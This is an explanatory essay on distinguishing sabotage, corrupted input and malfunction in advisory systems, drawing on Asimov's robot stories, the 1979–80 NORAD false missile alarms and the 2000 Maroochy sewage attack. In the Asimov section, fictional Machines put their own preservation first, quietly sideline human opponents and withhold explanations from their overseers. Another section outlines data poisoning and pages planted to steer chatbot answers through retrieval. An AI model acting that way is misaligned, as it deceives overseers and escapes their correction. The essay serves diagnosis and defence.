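# Planted false data and apparent machine errors: how operators can tell sabotage from malfunction

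## Asimov's story of the erring Machines and the possible explanations of an error

An advisory system is a machine that takes in data and gives people warnings, estimates, answers or recommendations on which they act. Examples include the computers that watch for missile launches, the control software of a power grid, the alarm that warns a pilot of rising ground, and a chatbot that answers questions about the news. All of them are sometimes wrong. A wrong answer may come from a defect in the machine or from false information that somebody has given to a sound machine. The person reading the answer often cannot tell which, because both kinds of error look the same on the screen.

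Sabotage and malfunction call for different remedies. An engineer who mistakes sabotage for a malfunction will replace good parts while the saboteur carries on. The opposite mistake leaves the broken part in place while officials look for a culprit who does not exist, and they may well punish someone innocent.

The American science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov (1920–92) worked through the problem before most such systems existed. His short story "The Evitable Conflict" appeared in the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* in June 1950, and later that year it became the last of the linked robot stories in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950). The story is a good starting point because its characters argue aloud for each possible explanation in turn, which makes the mistakes in their reasoning easy to find.

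### The errors, and the first two explanations

In the year 2052, four enormous calculating Machines, one for each region of the Earth, plan the world economy. They are robots bound by the First Law of Robotics, which forbids them to hurt a human being or let one come to harm by doing nothing. They cannot give orders, but people follow their advice because it has always been good.

Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, has noticed several small errors in the world economy. World Steel has produced 20,000 long tons too much, the Mexican Canal is two months late, the mercury mines at Almaden in Spain have fallen short since the spring, and a hydroponics plant at Tientsin in China is laying men off. None of this is serious in itself; the surplus steel would cover a few days of world demand. But the Machines had ended waste and shortage, and Byerley believes they had ended war as well, so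 he thinks the errors could be the first step towards a final war. He takes the matter to Susan Calvin, who studies robot behaviour for the manufacturer, U. S. Robots.

The obvious explanation is a *fault*, meaning a defect in the machine itself (in its hardware, software or model of the world) that makes it produce wrong outputs from correct inputs. Vincent Silver, the company's Director of Research, says that the Machines can have no faults, because they correct themselves and an error in their circuits would violate the laws of nature. Byerley asks him to have his staff check anyway, and Silver replies that no human could. A team of mathematicians spent years designing one artificial brain, used it to design a more complicated one, and repeated the process through ten steps. Nobody can follow the result in detail, so nobody can test Silver's claim.

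Silver and Byerley give a Machine the original data behind the steel decision, its own answer and the record of what has happened since, and ask it to explain the discrepancy. It replies, "The matter admits of no explanation." Silver suggests that either the Machine might have too little data, which he thinks unlikely, or the First Law might prevent it from answering at all when the data imply that it could harm a human being. Calvin later finds a third explanation. The experiment is flawed because a machine's account of its own error is another output of the machine under suspicion, and deserves no more trust than the answer about steel.

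Byerley believes Silver and moves to the second explanation. If the Machines cannot err and their answers are wrong, somebody must be giving them wrong data. Such *corrupted input* is false data, planted or accidental, that leads a sound machine to a wrong output. Because all four Machines are giving imperfect results, he sets out on a tour of the four regions. Calvin points out that he can infer little from all four being affected. Each Machine uses the answers of the other three as data and assumes they are perfect, so one bad Machine would be enough to spoil the work of all. The two terms therefore depend on where one draws the boundary, since a fault in one Machine is a corrupted input to the next.

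### Mackenzie's argument that false data cannot get in

Hiram Mackenzie, Vice-Co-ordinator of the Northern Region, talks Byerley out of the second explanation. He knows some robotics and regrets that his three colleagues do not. He first points out that both people and mechanical devices screen all data. But he does not rely on this safeguard, because people make mistakes and take bribes, and mechanical devices break.

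His main argument is that a wrong datum is one that is inconsistent with all other known data, and that neither people nor the Machine have any other criterion. If the Machine were told to direct farming on the basis of an average July temperature in Iowa of 57 degrees Fahrenheit, it would give no answer. It would reject the figure because the other data it has received over the years make the probability of such a July virtually nil. This is a *consistency check*, a test of whether a piece of data agrees with all the other data at hand.

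Mackenzie says a false datum could enter only as part of a self-consistent whole, all of it subtly wrong in a way that is either too delicate for the Machine to detect or outside its experience. He calls the first kind of error beyond human capacity and the second "almost so", becoming more nearly so as the Machine's experience grows. Byerley at once concludes that the Machine cannot be tampered with, and he leaves out the "almost" when he repeats the argument to Calvin.

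The Iowa example makes the check look stronger than it is. Suppose that July temperatures in Iowa are normally distributed from year to year, with an average of 74 degrees and a standard deviation of 2.5 degrees. A report of 57 would be nearly seven standard deviations below average, and any check would catch it. But a false report of 72 would be less than one standard deviation below average, and a check strict enough to reject it would also reject about four in ten true July figures. A saboteur who took two degrees off the reading of every weather station in the state would produce figures that agree with one another, and the planners' error would run in the same direction everywhere.

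Mackenzie might answer that false data small enough to escape detection is too small to matter. That may be true of some systems, but someone has to show it for each one. It is not true in general, because researchers have since proved that false measurements in an electric power grid can be self-consistent without being small.

The check has other weak points. It compares new data with old data, so it can be no more reliable than the old data. Mackenzie counts the Machine's growing experience as a protection, which it is if the earlier data are true. But if someone lowered the Iowa figures slightly each year for decades, the Machine would eventually reject the correct temperature. The check also rejects accurate data that are unusual. After a great volcanic eruption, a July average of 57 might be real, but the Machine would reject the figure and fail to plan for the cold when planning mattered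 most.

Mackenzie's phrase "beyond human capacity" covers only what people can do unaided. Calvin had said earlier the same evening that the Machines accept one another's answers as data. A defective Machine, or one with purposes of its own, could therefore give the other three a set of false figures too large, detailed and consistent for a person to produce. Nobody in the story connects her remark with Mackenzie's.

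Mackenzie suggests that the errors occur because the Machine lacks some of the relevant data. Byerley never takes up this explanation, perhaps because it is the dullest one offered. Mackenzie's example is cotton buyers, who grade a bale by pulling out a tuft, feeling it, teasing it apart and touching it with the tongue. They cannot say exactly what they are testing, so there is no data to enter and the Machine cannot replace them. Lincoln Ngoma, who runs the Tropic Region, recalls a labour shortage in Mexico that arose because there were too few women in the neighbourhood and nobody had thought to enter data on this. In such cases the Machine is working properly and all the data it has received are true but incomplete, so the error is neither a malfunction nor the result of corrupted input.

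Ching Hso-lin, Vice-Co-ordinator of the Eastern Region, puts the past year's waste at less than one-tenth of one percent of production. Byerley replies that in the Machine's first years it was nearer one-thousandth of one percent, so the rate may have risen as much as a hundredfold. Ching answers that the yeast industry has grown twentyfold and that errors grow with complication. Growth alone cannot explain the rise, because the waste is already a share of production, but complication might. Byerley never asks how much error to expect from a sound Machine doing a harder job, which he would need to know to tell whether complication explains the rise.

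### Advice not followed, and the case against the Society

After ruling out two explanations, Byerley proposes a third, that the data and the answers are correct but people ignore the answers. He suspects the Society for Humanity, an anti-Machine association of factory heads and directors who resent being what they call the Machine's office-boys. When they disregard good advice, the results are bad, the public loses faith in the Machines, and ambitious men can take power in the confusion.

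This is a theory of *sabotage*, meaning deliberate human action intended to make a system fail or appear to fail. A saboteur can cause a fault by damaging the machine, plant false data, or, as Byerley suspects, spoil the results after the machine has done its work properly. But data can also be false, and people can fail to follow advice, without any ill will. An investigator therefore has to establish separately where the error entered and whether anyone intended it.

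Byerley reaches his conclusion by elimination. He lists three possibilities, rejects two, and accepts the third. The form of the argument is valid, but it needs a complete list and sound reasons for each exclusion, and he has neither. He says of Silver's claim, and again of Mackenzie's, that he "must believe him". Yet Silver is vouching for his own company's product, and Mackenzie governs the region where Byerley believes the plot began. If Byerley gives each man a 90 percent chance of being right and treats the two as independent, the chance that both exclusions hold is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, before he considers the errors. The errors should lower that figure, since they are what one would expect if one of the two men were mistaken.

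Byerley's positive evidence is that members of the Society turn up wherever something has gone wrong. Five directors of World Steel belong to it, as does at least one of the men involved in Consolidated Cinnabar, which ran the Almaden mines. Francisco Villafranca, the engineer in charge of the Mexican Canal, and Rama Vrasayana, who lost an iodine plant in the East, are also members. Byerley thinks these facts all fit together. But he would find the same names if the members were victims of errors that somebody or something else caused, so the names don't help him tell whether the members were responsible.

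The list is also flawed because the Society recruits among the heads of large enterprises. One would expect to find members near the top of many such enterprises, including successful ones, and Byerley does not mention checking any of those. He also replaces Tientsin, one of the four troubles he began with, with Vrasayana's plant, which was not among them. No Society member appears in the Tientsin affair.

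The individual cases are weaker still. Vrasayana failed because a more efficient plant opened in the same city. Ching finds it natural that the Machine permitted the rival plant and is surprised only that it did not warn Vrasayana to renovate or combine, so by his account Vrasayana had no advice to ignore. At Almaden, Madame Szegeczowska, Vice-Co-ordinator for Europe, only wonders whether the directors consulted the Machine. They told her they had, and she admits she has no evidence to the contrary.

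The canal is the only case in which anyone ran a test. After a cave-in that killed no one, the managers fed Villafranca's data and assumptions through the Machine. The answer differed from the one he had used, which did not account for the effect of heavy rain on the contours of the cut. The managers blamed him. He protested that the Machine had given a different answer the first time and that he had followed it faithfully. He resigned rather than accept a lower post.

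In a sound re-run test, operators give the recorded inputs to a trusted copy of the machine to see whether it makes the same error. Here the managers used the Machine that Villafranca accused, and nobody produced a record of its first answer. Ngoma tells the story from memory because he cannot find the file. The second answer would have differed from Villafranca's figures if he had ignored the first, if the Machine had suffered a passing fault, or if it had misled him on purpose. A stored copy of the first answer would have shown whether he was telling the truth.

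On this evidence Byerley proposes to outlaw the Society, remove its members from every responsible post, and make all future executives and technicians swear that they do not belong to it. He concedes that this would sacrifice some civil liberties. He is ready to act while investigators are still examining the books of Consolidated Cinnabar, which might show whether the company received good advice and ignored it. If the Machines do have a fault, the ban would not fix it.

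### Calvin's answer

Calvin tells Byerley that the ban will not work because it rests on a false premise. She agrees, on no better grounds than his, that the Machines cannot be wrong and cannot be fed false data, but adds that they cannot be disobeyed either.

She reasons that whenever an executive departs from a Machine's instructions, the departure becomes part of the data for the next problem. The Machine learns how far he tends to stray and in which direction, and it adjusts its next answer to cancel the tendency. If the right output is 100 tons and a director always produces 10 tons more than he is told to, the Machine will tell him to produce 90, and he will produce 100.

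So disobedience cannot be the source of the apparent errors, and Calvin concludes that the Machines have made none. The Machines work for humanity as a whole, so for them the First Law forbids harm to humanity. Economic dislocation harms humanity most, and its most likely future cause is the destruction of the Machines. They therefore put their own preservation first, and are quietly moving their enemies out of positions of influence while harming each of them as little as possible. Vrasayana has another job, Villafranca no longer runs an important project, Consolidated Cinnabar is losing Almaden, and the directors of World Steel are losing control of the industry. Calvin takes the Machine's reply about the steel to mean that an explanation exists, but that the Machine will not admit it because knowing it would harm people.

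This is the fourth explanation, in which a machine pursues an aim its operators did not expect. No human has sabotaged anything, and nothing in the machine is broken. It applies a rule from its makers more widely than they had foreseen.

Calvin's theory has some merit. If Byerley is right, a group of capable and ambitious men have all chosen a method that ruins them first, and his reply that this is a sacrifice they accept is rather weak. Calvin's theory predicts that the losses will be mild and fall on members of the Society. It is also consistent with the missing warning that puzzled Ching.

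Calvin's explanation is nonetheless very hard to refute. If an executive follows the Machine's advice and does well, the Machine wanted him to do well; if he follows it and fails, the Machine wanted him out. If he disobeys, the Machine foresaw it and allowed for it. Calvin also counts the Machine's silence as support for her explanation. When Byerley objects that she is guessing, she agrees and says that people can only "keep on guessing". She does predict that Byerley will meet trouble at every turn if he tries to ban the Society, but the story ends before he tries. Even if he had failed, there would have been ordinary explanations, since legislatures sometimes decline to ban associations, and if he had succeeded, she could have said that the Machines had no objection.

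The underlying claim that a Machine can allow for disobedience is also too strong, because it can do so only as far as it can predict the disobedience. If a director obeys for twenty years and then stops, the Machine has no pattern of disobedience to correct for. If a director departs from its instructions at random, the Machine can correct for the average effect but not for the departure on any particular day.

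Outcomes alone, then, will not test Calvin's theory, but a record of the advice might. Take a log that holds what went into the machine, what came out and what people did about it. In the simplest case, with one cause at work, the four explanations would leave these traces:

| Explanation | Is the input true? | Is the output right for that input, by the operators' standard? | Do people follow it? |
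|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Yes | No | Yes |
| Corrupted input | No | Yes | Yes |
| Advice not followed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unexpected aim | Yes | No | Yes |

Such a log would separate Byerley's theory, in which members of the Society ignored good advice, from Calvin's, in which they followed bad advice. Calvin's compensating Machine would show up as a run of advice that looks wrong, given to a man who never follows it, with good results. But the log would not separate Calvin's theory from a plain fault, since the first and last rows are the same. To tell those two apart, an investigator has to compare losses among members and non-members. A fair count would be some evidence, because a worn-out relay would not single out members, but it would not be proof, since a defect that affected only certain industries would also produce a pattern.

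### Several causes at once

Byerley and Calvin both assume that a single explanation will cover all the apparent errors. That assumption fails completely in a story Asimov published eleven years later, "The Machine That Won the War" (*The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction*, October 1961). Earth has just defeated an enemy called Deneb, and everyone credits Multivac, the immense computer that directed the war. Three men who ran it sit in its underground chambers and confess to one another.

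John Henderson, the chief programmer, speaks first. He believed that the data reaching him were unreliable, so he altered them by intuition "until they looked right", a phrase that Literariness' *Analysis of Isaac Asimov’s The Machine That Won the War* (2021) quotes from the story. Max Jablonsky, the chief interpreter, then says that Multivac, left short of staff and spare parts by the war, was not working properly anyway, and that he had been correcting its conclusions by intuition as well. Lamar Swift, the executive director of the Solar Federation, observes that he had therefore received a man-made interpretation of man-made data. He had not trusted it and had made his decisions by tossing a coin.

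Three of the explanations offered in the earlier story applied to Multivac during the same war: its input was corrupted, the machine was faulty, and its users did not follow its advice. An investigator who stopped after finding one of these would have identified a real problem but wrongly concluded that it explained the results. Reasoning by elimination would have misled him even more, because proof of the machine fault that Jablonsky knew about would have seemed to clear Henderson's data.

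None of this was sabotage, because each man meant to help. Henderson's tampering is also an awkward case for Mackenzie, since someone who adjusts data until they look right is making them pass a consistency check against his own expectations. The tampering comes to light because Henderson chooses to reveal it, not through Multivac.

In *Summary and Analysis of Isaac Asimov's 'The Machine That Won the War'*, Tearle (2023) explains that Henderson had not spoken earlier because the whole war effort depended on Multivac, and he expected his superiors to replace him if he pointed out its shortcomings. Jablonsky kept quiet about the technical faults for the same reason. The people best placed to report a problem had the most to lose by reporting it. Earth won, so nobody had cause to ask whether the machine had worked, whereas Byerley had some surplus steel to make him suspicious.

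### Where false data can enter a modern system

Asimov's characters speak of data "fed" to a machine as though it could enter at only one point. In March 2026, Deseret News discussed "The Evitable Conflict" alongside present uses of artificial intelligence, including screening job applicants, managing supply chains and detecting financial fraud. Such systems can take in data at as many as three points, and false data has a different effect at each.

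The earliest point at which false data can enter a present-day model is its training. The model is a large set of numbers, which a training program adjusts until the model's outputs resemble the training examples or score well against them. Planting false or harmful examples in the training data is called *data poisoning*, and it changes those numbers. The model can then give a wrong answer even when every question is honest and every reading is accurate. It now has a fault in the strict sense, although the cause was corrupted input some months earlier. A copy of the model has the same fault, so getting the same error from a copy doesn't rule out sabotage. The nearest equivalent in the story is what Mackenzie calls the Machine's experience, and he never considers that it might be false.

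Live measurements, such as temperatures, flows, voltages and positions from a satellite receiver, come in while the system is running. Iowa's July average is one example. An attacker can falsify a reading at the instrument or on its way to the computer, or send a false signal that a receiver accepts as genuine, which is called *spoofing*. The machine itself keeps working properly, and its answers are generally correct again once the true readings return, unless it has stored the false ones and goes on using them. If nobody recorded the readings, an engineer who arrives the next morning will find nothing wrong with the machine or the instruments, and may reasonably conclude that the fault was temporary. However, a consistency check can test live measurements against physical laws as well as past data, for example by checking that the water leaving one pipe is accounted for elsewhere.

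The third opening for false data is the retrieved document. Many chatbots are built on language models, which are programs that have learned to produce text from large amounts of existing text. When a user asks a question, many of these chatbots search the web or a company's files and add what they find to the model's input. Anyone who can publish a page can therefore try to get a sentence from it into the answer without touching the model or its training data, and can take the page down the next day. No physical law limits what a page can claim, and agreement among pages is poor evidence because one person can write twenty of them.

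An operator who still has the original question can ask it again with search switched off. If the false statement disappears, it probably came from a retrieved document. If it remains, the more likely cause is the training data or a defect that nobody planted. Even then, the falsehood may have started in the retrieved document, because a document that a chatbot retrieves this month can be in the training data of next year's model.

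## False missile warnings at NORAD: a test tape in 1979 and a failed chip in 1980

On 9 November 1979, and again on 3 June 1980, screens in American military command posts falsely showed a large number of Soviet missiles on their way to the United States. Officers saw nearly the same thing both times, but the causes were different, and neither was sabotage. In November, data from an exercise got into the live warning system, and the computers reported it as they would have reported a real attack. This is corrupted input, one of the explanations that Asimov's characters consider. In June, the equipment that sent out the warning messages was at fault, because a failed chip changed the numbers in them.

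In each alarm, officers had minutes to decide whether the attack was real, and engineers then spent months working out why the screens had shown one. Comparing the two alarms is useful because the tests that quickly ruled out an attack did much less to explain the false warnings.

### How warnings reached the command posts

NORAD is the joint command through which the United States and Canada watch for air and missile attack. Its computers were inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Senators Hart and Goldwater described the warning system in *Recent False Alerts From the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), after the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked them to investigate it. Infrared satellites detected the heat of a missile's motor shortly after launch, and radars detected the missile itself some minutes later. Because the two kinds of sensor respond to different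 physical effects, each could be used to check the other.

Four command posts monitored the results: NORAD's own; the Nebraska headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and an alternate centre at Fort Ritchie in Maryland. The satellites and the Pave Paws radar, which was used to detect missiles fired from submarines, sent their data directly to all four. Other sensors, including the BMEWS radars used to detect missiles fired from Soviet territory, sent data only to NORAD, which analysed it and passed on the results. SAC officers therefore had both NORAD's analysis and some of the raw data.

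Ambiguous readings were routine. In the eighteen months to the end of June 1980, duty officers held 147 "missile display conferences", about eight a month, over detections of possible threats to North America. The same period had four threat assessment conferences, the next step up, which brought in more senior people such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would have brought in the President, but nobody had ever convened one.

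A missile from the Soviet Union would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine could take less. Bombers still on the ground when the missiles hit would be lost, so SAC's duty officer had orders to send the crews to their aircraft at any indication of an attack, before anyone had checked whether it was real.

### November 1979

Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, explained the first alarm in a memorandum to President Jimmy Carter, which William Odom, a military aide in the White House, forwarded with *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). Brown wrote that a test scenario had appeared on the NORAD display as a mass raid, with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The system automatically sent the same warning to the other command posts. A headline from the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified papers, gives the total on the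 screens as 1,400 missiles.

NORAD's staff did not immediately recognise the data as false and began the procedures for responding to a mass attack. Wright (2015) explains in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the display had all the features of an attempt to destroy American command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. It also appeared at more than one command post, so it did not look like a local fault.

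Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed discrepancies, and NORAD's staff began to notice them at about the same time. The satellites and radars were working, but the satellites showed no launches and the radars had detected none of the 200 submarine missiles. The Pentagon centre had called a threat assessment conference, which concluded less than six minutes after the first alarm that there was no attack. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, perhaps because it counts from when the test data appeared.

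By then NORAD had launched ten fighters, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, a modified Boeing 747 from which the President could direct a nuclear war, had also left Andrews Air Force Base, without the President or Brown on board.

Accounts differ on whether the nuclear forces reacted. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. His account is probably better evidence because he wrote it within two weeks, in a top-secret memorandum, but he was also defending his own department's system.

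### June 1980

An early sign of the second failure came on 28 May 1980. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told Carter that SAC's display had shown 2,020 missiles for six seconds. Nobody had time to react, but NORAD began to investigate.

On 3 June, at about 2:26 a.m. Eastern time according to the Senate report, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles. Eighteen seconds later it showed more, and the count soon reached 200. SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, where officers said they had no sign of a launch. Within two minutes of the first warning, SAC's duty controller had nevertheless ordered the alert crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The display then cleared, and SAC told the crews to shut down the engines but stay on board.

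Six minutes after the first false display, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles, supposedly detected by BMEWS. After twelve minutes, the Pentagon's screen, which had been blank, began to show 200 missiles. Shortly afterwards it showed 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which had apparently already landed. The senior duty officer at the Pentagon, who had called a missile display conference, now raised it to a threat assessment conference.

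Hart and Goldwater say he did this to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the higher conference triggered standard procedures, under which the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. The National Security Archive says it stayed up for several hours. The President's airborne command post had taxied into position at Andrews and stopped there, according to a fact sheet that Carter's national security adviser, Brzezinski (1980), passed to Brown. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, and SAC ended its alert a minute later. Brown (1980) told Carter in *False Missile Alerts* that the right people had recognised the warning as false much sooner, within two or three minutes.

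The most famous telephone call from the two alarms was probably made on 3 June 1980. Robert Gates, a former member of the National Security Council staff, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report some 250 Soviet missiles, then rang back to say there were 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates blamed exercise tapes, and the National Security Archive in 2012 dated the call to November 1979. Kimball (2019) gives the June date, which fits the hour better. The National Security Archive also quotes Odom describing the June conference call as "eerie". The failed chip could have produced a count of 2,200 but not 250.

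The third alarm of this kind came on the afternoon of 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the error. SAC's display showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles, and the bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the displays, and SAC stood the crews down after 17 minutes. The President's airborne command post did not move this time, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

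### How the officers recognised the false warnings

In both years the best evidence came directly from the sensors. An *independent measurement* is a reading of the same fact from a source that a suspected saboteur does not control. If the suspected cause is a fault, the reading must not pass through the suspect equipment. The false data entered at NORAD in November 1979, and the error in June 1980 arose as messages left NORAD. The direct lines from the satellites and the Pave Paws radars bypassed both places.

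These lines showed no missiles, but that was evidence against an attack only if the sensors were working. Brown's statement that the satellites and radars were operating normally in November was therefore essential evidence. The direct lines also covered only some of the sensors. When SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles detected by the BMEWS radars, SAC could not check those radars directly. But it could see that the satellites, which should have detected the launches several minutes before the radars, had not detected them.

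Checking one sensor would not always have been enough. On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo tracked an old rocket body that was about to fall from orbit and generated a false report of a launch and impact. The error was in the raw reading, so someone had to compare it with data from a different kind of sensor.

The June officers had two further reasons for disbelief, which Hart and Goldwater learned from interviews with Air Force personnel. The numbers did not follow any sequence one would expect in a real attack, and the command posts were receiving different numbers. Brown's memorandum and NORAD's *3/6 June False Indications*, a talking paper prepared that July, show how badly the displays disagreed:

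| Command post | 28 May | 3 June | 6 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, Nebraska | 2,020 | 2, then 200, later 2,020 | 2,000 |
| Pentagon | None | 200, later 220 | A single-digit count |
| Fort Ritchie | A count in the thousands | None | 2,020 |
| NORAD, Colorado | None | None | None |

All four posts should have had the same data, so the disagreement suggested that something had gone wrong between NORAD's computers and the other screens. In November, the false attack appeared at several posts, but their agreement was weak evidence that it was real because they were all receiving the data from NORAD. The exercise data came from people whose job was to make a simulated attack convincing, so it was much closer than the June numbers to the self-consistent falsehood that Mackenzie considered almost impossible to construct.

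Disagreement between displays suggests a fault but does not prove one. A saboteur who wanted officers to believe in an attack would try to send every post the same numbers, but one who only wanted them to distrust the system might send nonsense.

### How engineers traced the causes

In 1979, a test of NORAD's new 427M computer system used software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the software's output somehow crossed into the regular warning display. Press reports that November said that someone at NORAD had loaded the wrong tape, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion.

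NORAD never found out exactly how the false input reached its warning computers in 1979. Its commander, Hartinger (1980), reported to the Air Force Chief of Staff in March that four months of work, ending with a final test on 14 February, had not reproduced the failure of the Message Generator Recorder. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had been at fault. The warning computers processed the false input correctly, so "corrupted input" describes what happened to them. But a fault in the recorder may have put the input there, in which case the alarm began with a malfunction.

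The June investigators had more evidence because NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. When NORAD had detected no missiles, the spaces for the number of missiles were supposed to hold zeros, so any other digit was an error. This amounted to a *known-answer test*, in which operators give a live machine an input whose correct output they already know. But the test messages had the same format as a real warning, so a failed test appeared on the displays as an attack.

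After 3 June, NORAD's engineers analysed the recorded data, installed a software trap to catch any repeat of the error, and returned the computers to the configuration they had been in that night. According to the Senate report, the error returned at 3:38 p.m. on 6 June. The trap failed to stop it, and because the engineers were using the live system, SAC's crews ran to their bombers.

The engineers used the suspect equipment rather than a trusted copy because they wanted to see whether it would fail again, and it did. The false counts came back with the old configuration, again without any detections by the sensors, which was strong evidence of a fault. This evidence was better than what the managers of Asimov's canal got when they ran Villafranca's figures again, because the engineers knew what the correct output was.

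They could also narrow down where the error arose, because NORAD's main computer had never indicated an attack and NORAD's own screens, which received their data by another route, had stayed clear. The false numbers therefore had to come from the equipment that turned the computer's results into messages for the other posts. Investigators traced them to one integrated circuit in a communications multiplexer, which assembled the outgoing messages. The circuit had been randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s in messages to different command posts. This explains why the counts in the table that can be read exactly contain only 2s and 0s.

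The evidence for a fault in the communications equipment was stronger than the evidence that this particular chip had failed. Several laboratories examined tarnish on the chip's pins and concluded that the tarnish had not caused the failure. In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again under test. This did not rule out the chip, because an intermittent fault can easily disappear during testing.

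### What NORAD changed

The first changes dealt with test data. Brown prohibited anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. Such warnings soon proved useful. On 5 March 1980, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), a computer at a Pave Paws site under test treated a simulated target as real. The next day, a wrongly set switch at a satellite ground station in Australia caused test data to be sent out as real. Staff recognised both errors at once. For the second test, NORAD had given users 72 hours' notice, switched on warning lights and kept a voice line open.

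A more lasting remedy was to move the testing elsewhere. NORAD had requested a separate test computer before the November 1979 alarm, but was refused for lack of funds. On 29 September 1980, a test facility physically and electrically separate from Cheyenne Mountain began work in Colorado Springs. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, judged in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that this should prevent errors like the one in November.

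For the June fault, NORAD first switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software, which avoided the suspect device whichever part of it was bad. Engineers then removed the missile counts from the line-check messages. They gave NORAD's officers a display of what was going out to the other posts, which the officers previously could not see. They also added a cyclic redundancy check, in which the sender calculates a short number from a message's contents and the receiver repeats the calculation. If the results differ, the message changed in transit.

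Such a check can catch a chip that alters digits after the sender has done the calculation. It would not have caught the November data, because a false message that arrives as sent passes the check. A separate test facility would not have stopped the chip from failing. GAO told Congress in 1985 that the remedies for the test procedures and the 46-cent chip had cost more than $16 million.

SAC also changed its orders so that, under most conditions, the duty officer had to compare NORAD's warning with the data coming directly from the sensors before sending crews to their aircraft. This check made a false alert less likely but took up some of the time the old orders had been meant to save.

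Investigators disagreed about how dangerous the alarms had been. GAO wrote in 1981 that the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis, while Hart and Goldwater insisted that the June incidents had brought the country nowhere near nuclear war. The senators worried more about a real attack beginning while controllers were still looking for the source of a false alarm. The controllers had dealt well with false data when there was no attack, but the senators doubted that they could have handled both at once.

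## The Maroochy sewage network in 2000: three months of faults made by one man

In early 2000, Vitek Boden sabotaged the sewage network of Maroochy Shire, in the Australian state of Queensland, by sending false radio messages to its control system from his car. He had supervised the system's installation. Pumps stopped, alarms did not arrive, and the central computer lost contact with pumping stations, all of which looked like ordinary faults in a new system. NORAD's officers had ruled out an attack within minutes, before its engineers looked for the cause of the false warnings. Maroochy's engineers spent nearly two months looking for a fault before they could show that somebody was attacking the network.

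The record of Boden's trial covers much of the diagnosis. In *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, Abrams and Weiss used the court's judgment to reconstruct the engineers' actions and testimony.

### The network and its faults

The shire had about 120,000 people. Its sewer network had 142 pumping stations and carried an average of 35 million litres a day. The contractor, Hunter Watertech, had equipped each station with a small computer that started and stopped the pumps on instructions from a control centre and sent back alarms and other data. The messages travelled by two-way radio through repeater stations, and each carried a number identifying the station that sent it.

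Engineers call this kind of system SCADA, for "supervisory control and data acquisition". The staff relied on its alarms to learn which stations needed attention, and it also controlled the pumps. Anyone who could send it false messages could therefore hide a real failure from the staff or cause one.

Boden had been Hunter Watertech's site supervisor on the project for about two years. He resigned on 3 December 1999 after a disagreement with the company and asked the council for a job. The council told him to ask again later, then turned him down in January.

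Until late January the staff had never recorded more than three or four faults a day, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). The number then rose sharply. Besides the stopped pumps and missing alarms, the staff saw false alarms, pumps that ran continually, and stations whose settings had changed. One stopped pump meant little, because a new system has some faults of its own. The sudden rise above the earlier count showed that something had changed, though bad software could have caused it as easily as a saboteur.

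### What the engineers suspected first

Mark Tripcony was operations coordinator at Maroochy Water Services, the council's water utility. He told a conference six years later that staff had first suspected a neighbouring control system or poorly implemented software (Crawford, 2006, *Utility hack led to security overhaul*). Robert Stringfellow, the civil engineer in charge of the shire's water and sewage, said it was easier at first to blame installation mistakes. This was also reasonable with such a new system, because installation mistakes are much more common than sabotage.

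The council called Hunter Watertech back to reinstall all the software and check the whole system. If the cause was a damaged copy of the software or a wrongly entered setting, a clean installation should have fixed the faults, but they continued. The cause could still have been a mistake in Hunter Watertech's design of the program, which every fresh copy would contain, or someone outside changing the settings again after the reinstallation.

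The settings kept changing. Stringfellow said the system could not have made these changes automatically, and he concluded that someone outside was getting in by radio. Tripcony described how, at around 11 one night, an engineer altering the settings of some pumping stations saw them being changed back. This went on for about half an hour, and the staff realised they had an intruder.

Stringfellow's argument, like Silver's claim in Asimov's story that the Machines could not err, depends on knowing what the machine cannot do. Stringfellow had better grounds, because Hunter Watertech had written the software that changed the stations' settings, so its engineers could in principle check everything the system did by itself. Without such a check, the engineer's experience at 11 p.m. would have had an innocent explanation, since some programs are designed to restore their own settings.

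### Recording the radio traffic

In the first weeks the engineers could see the faults but not the messages that came before them, because the system kept no log. When they found a pump switched off, they could not tell whether the station's computer had stopped it without cause or in response to an instruction. Abrams and Weiss concluded that the equipment recorded too little for anyone to determine the cause of a fault.

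Idaho National Laboratory says that in early February Hunter Watertech installed a program that logged all signals, messages and traffic on the radio network. The company gave the investigation to an employee named Yager, who could now look for a message that would explain a malfunction. For example, if a pump had stopped because it received an instruction to stop, the pump was not broken. Yager came to believe that people were causing many of the problems, and other technical experts agreed.

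Yet the engineers were not sure until about five weeks after logging began, partly because the log could not confirm where each message came from. A *provenance record* is a log of where each piece of data came from, when it arrived and who changed it. Yager's log gave the time of each message, but the only evidence of its origin was the station number it carried, which the sender chose. When a false message used a real station's number, which is spoofing as defined earlier, the log recorded it as if that station had sent it.

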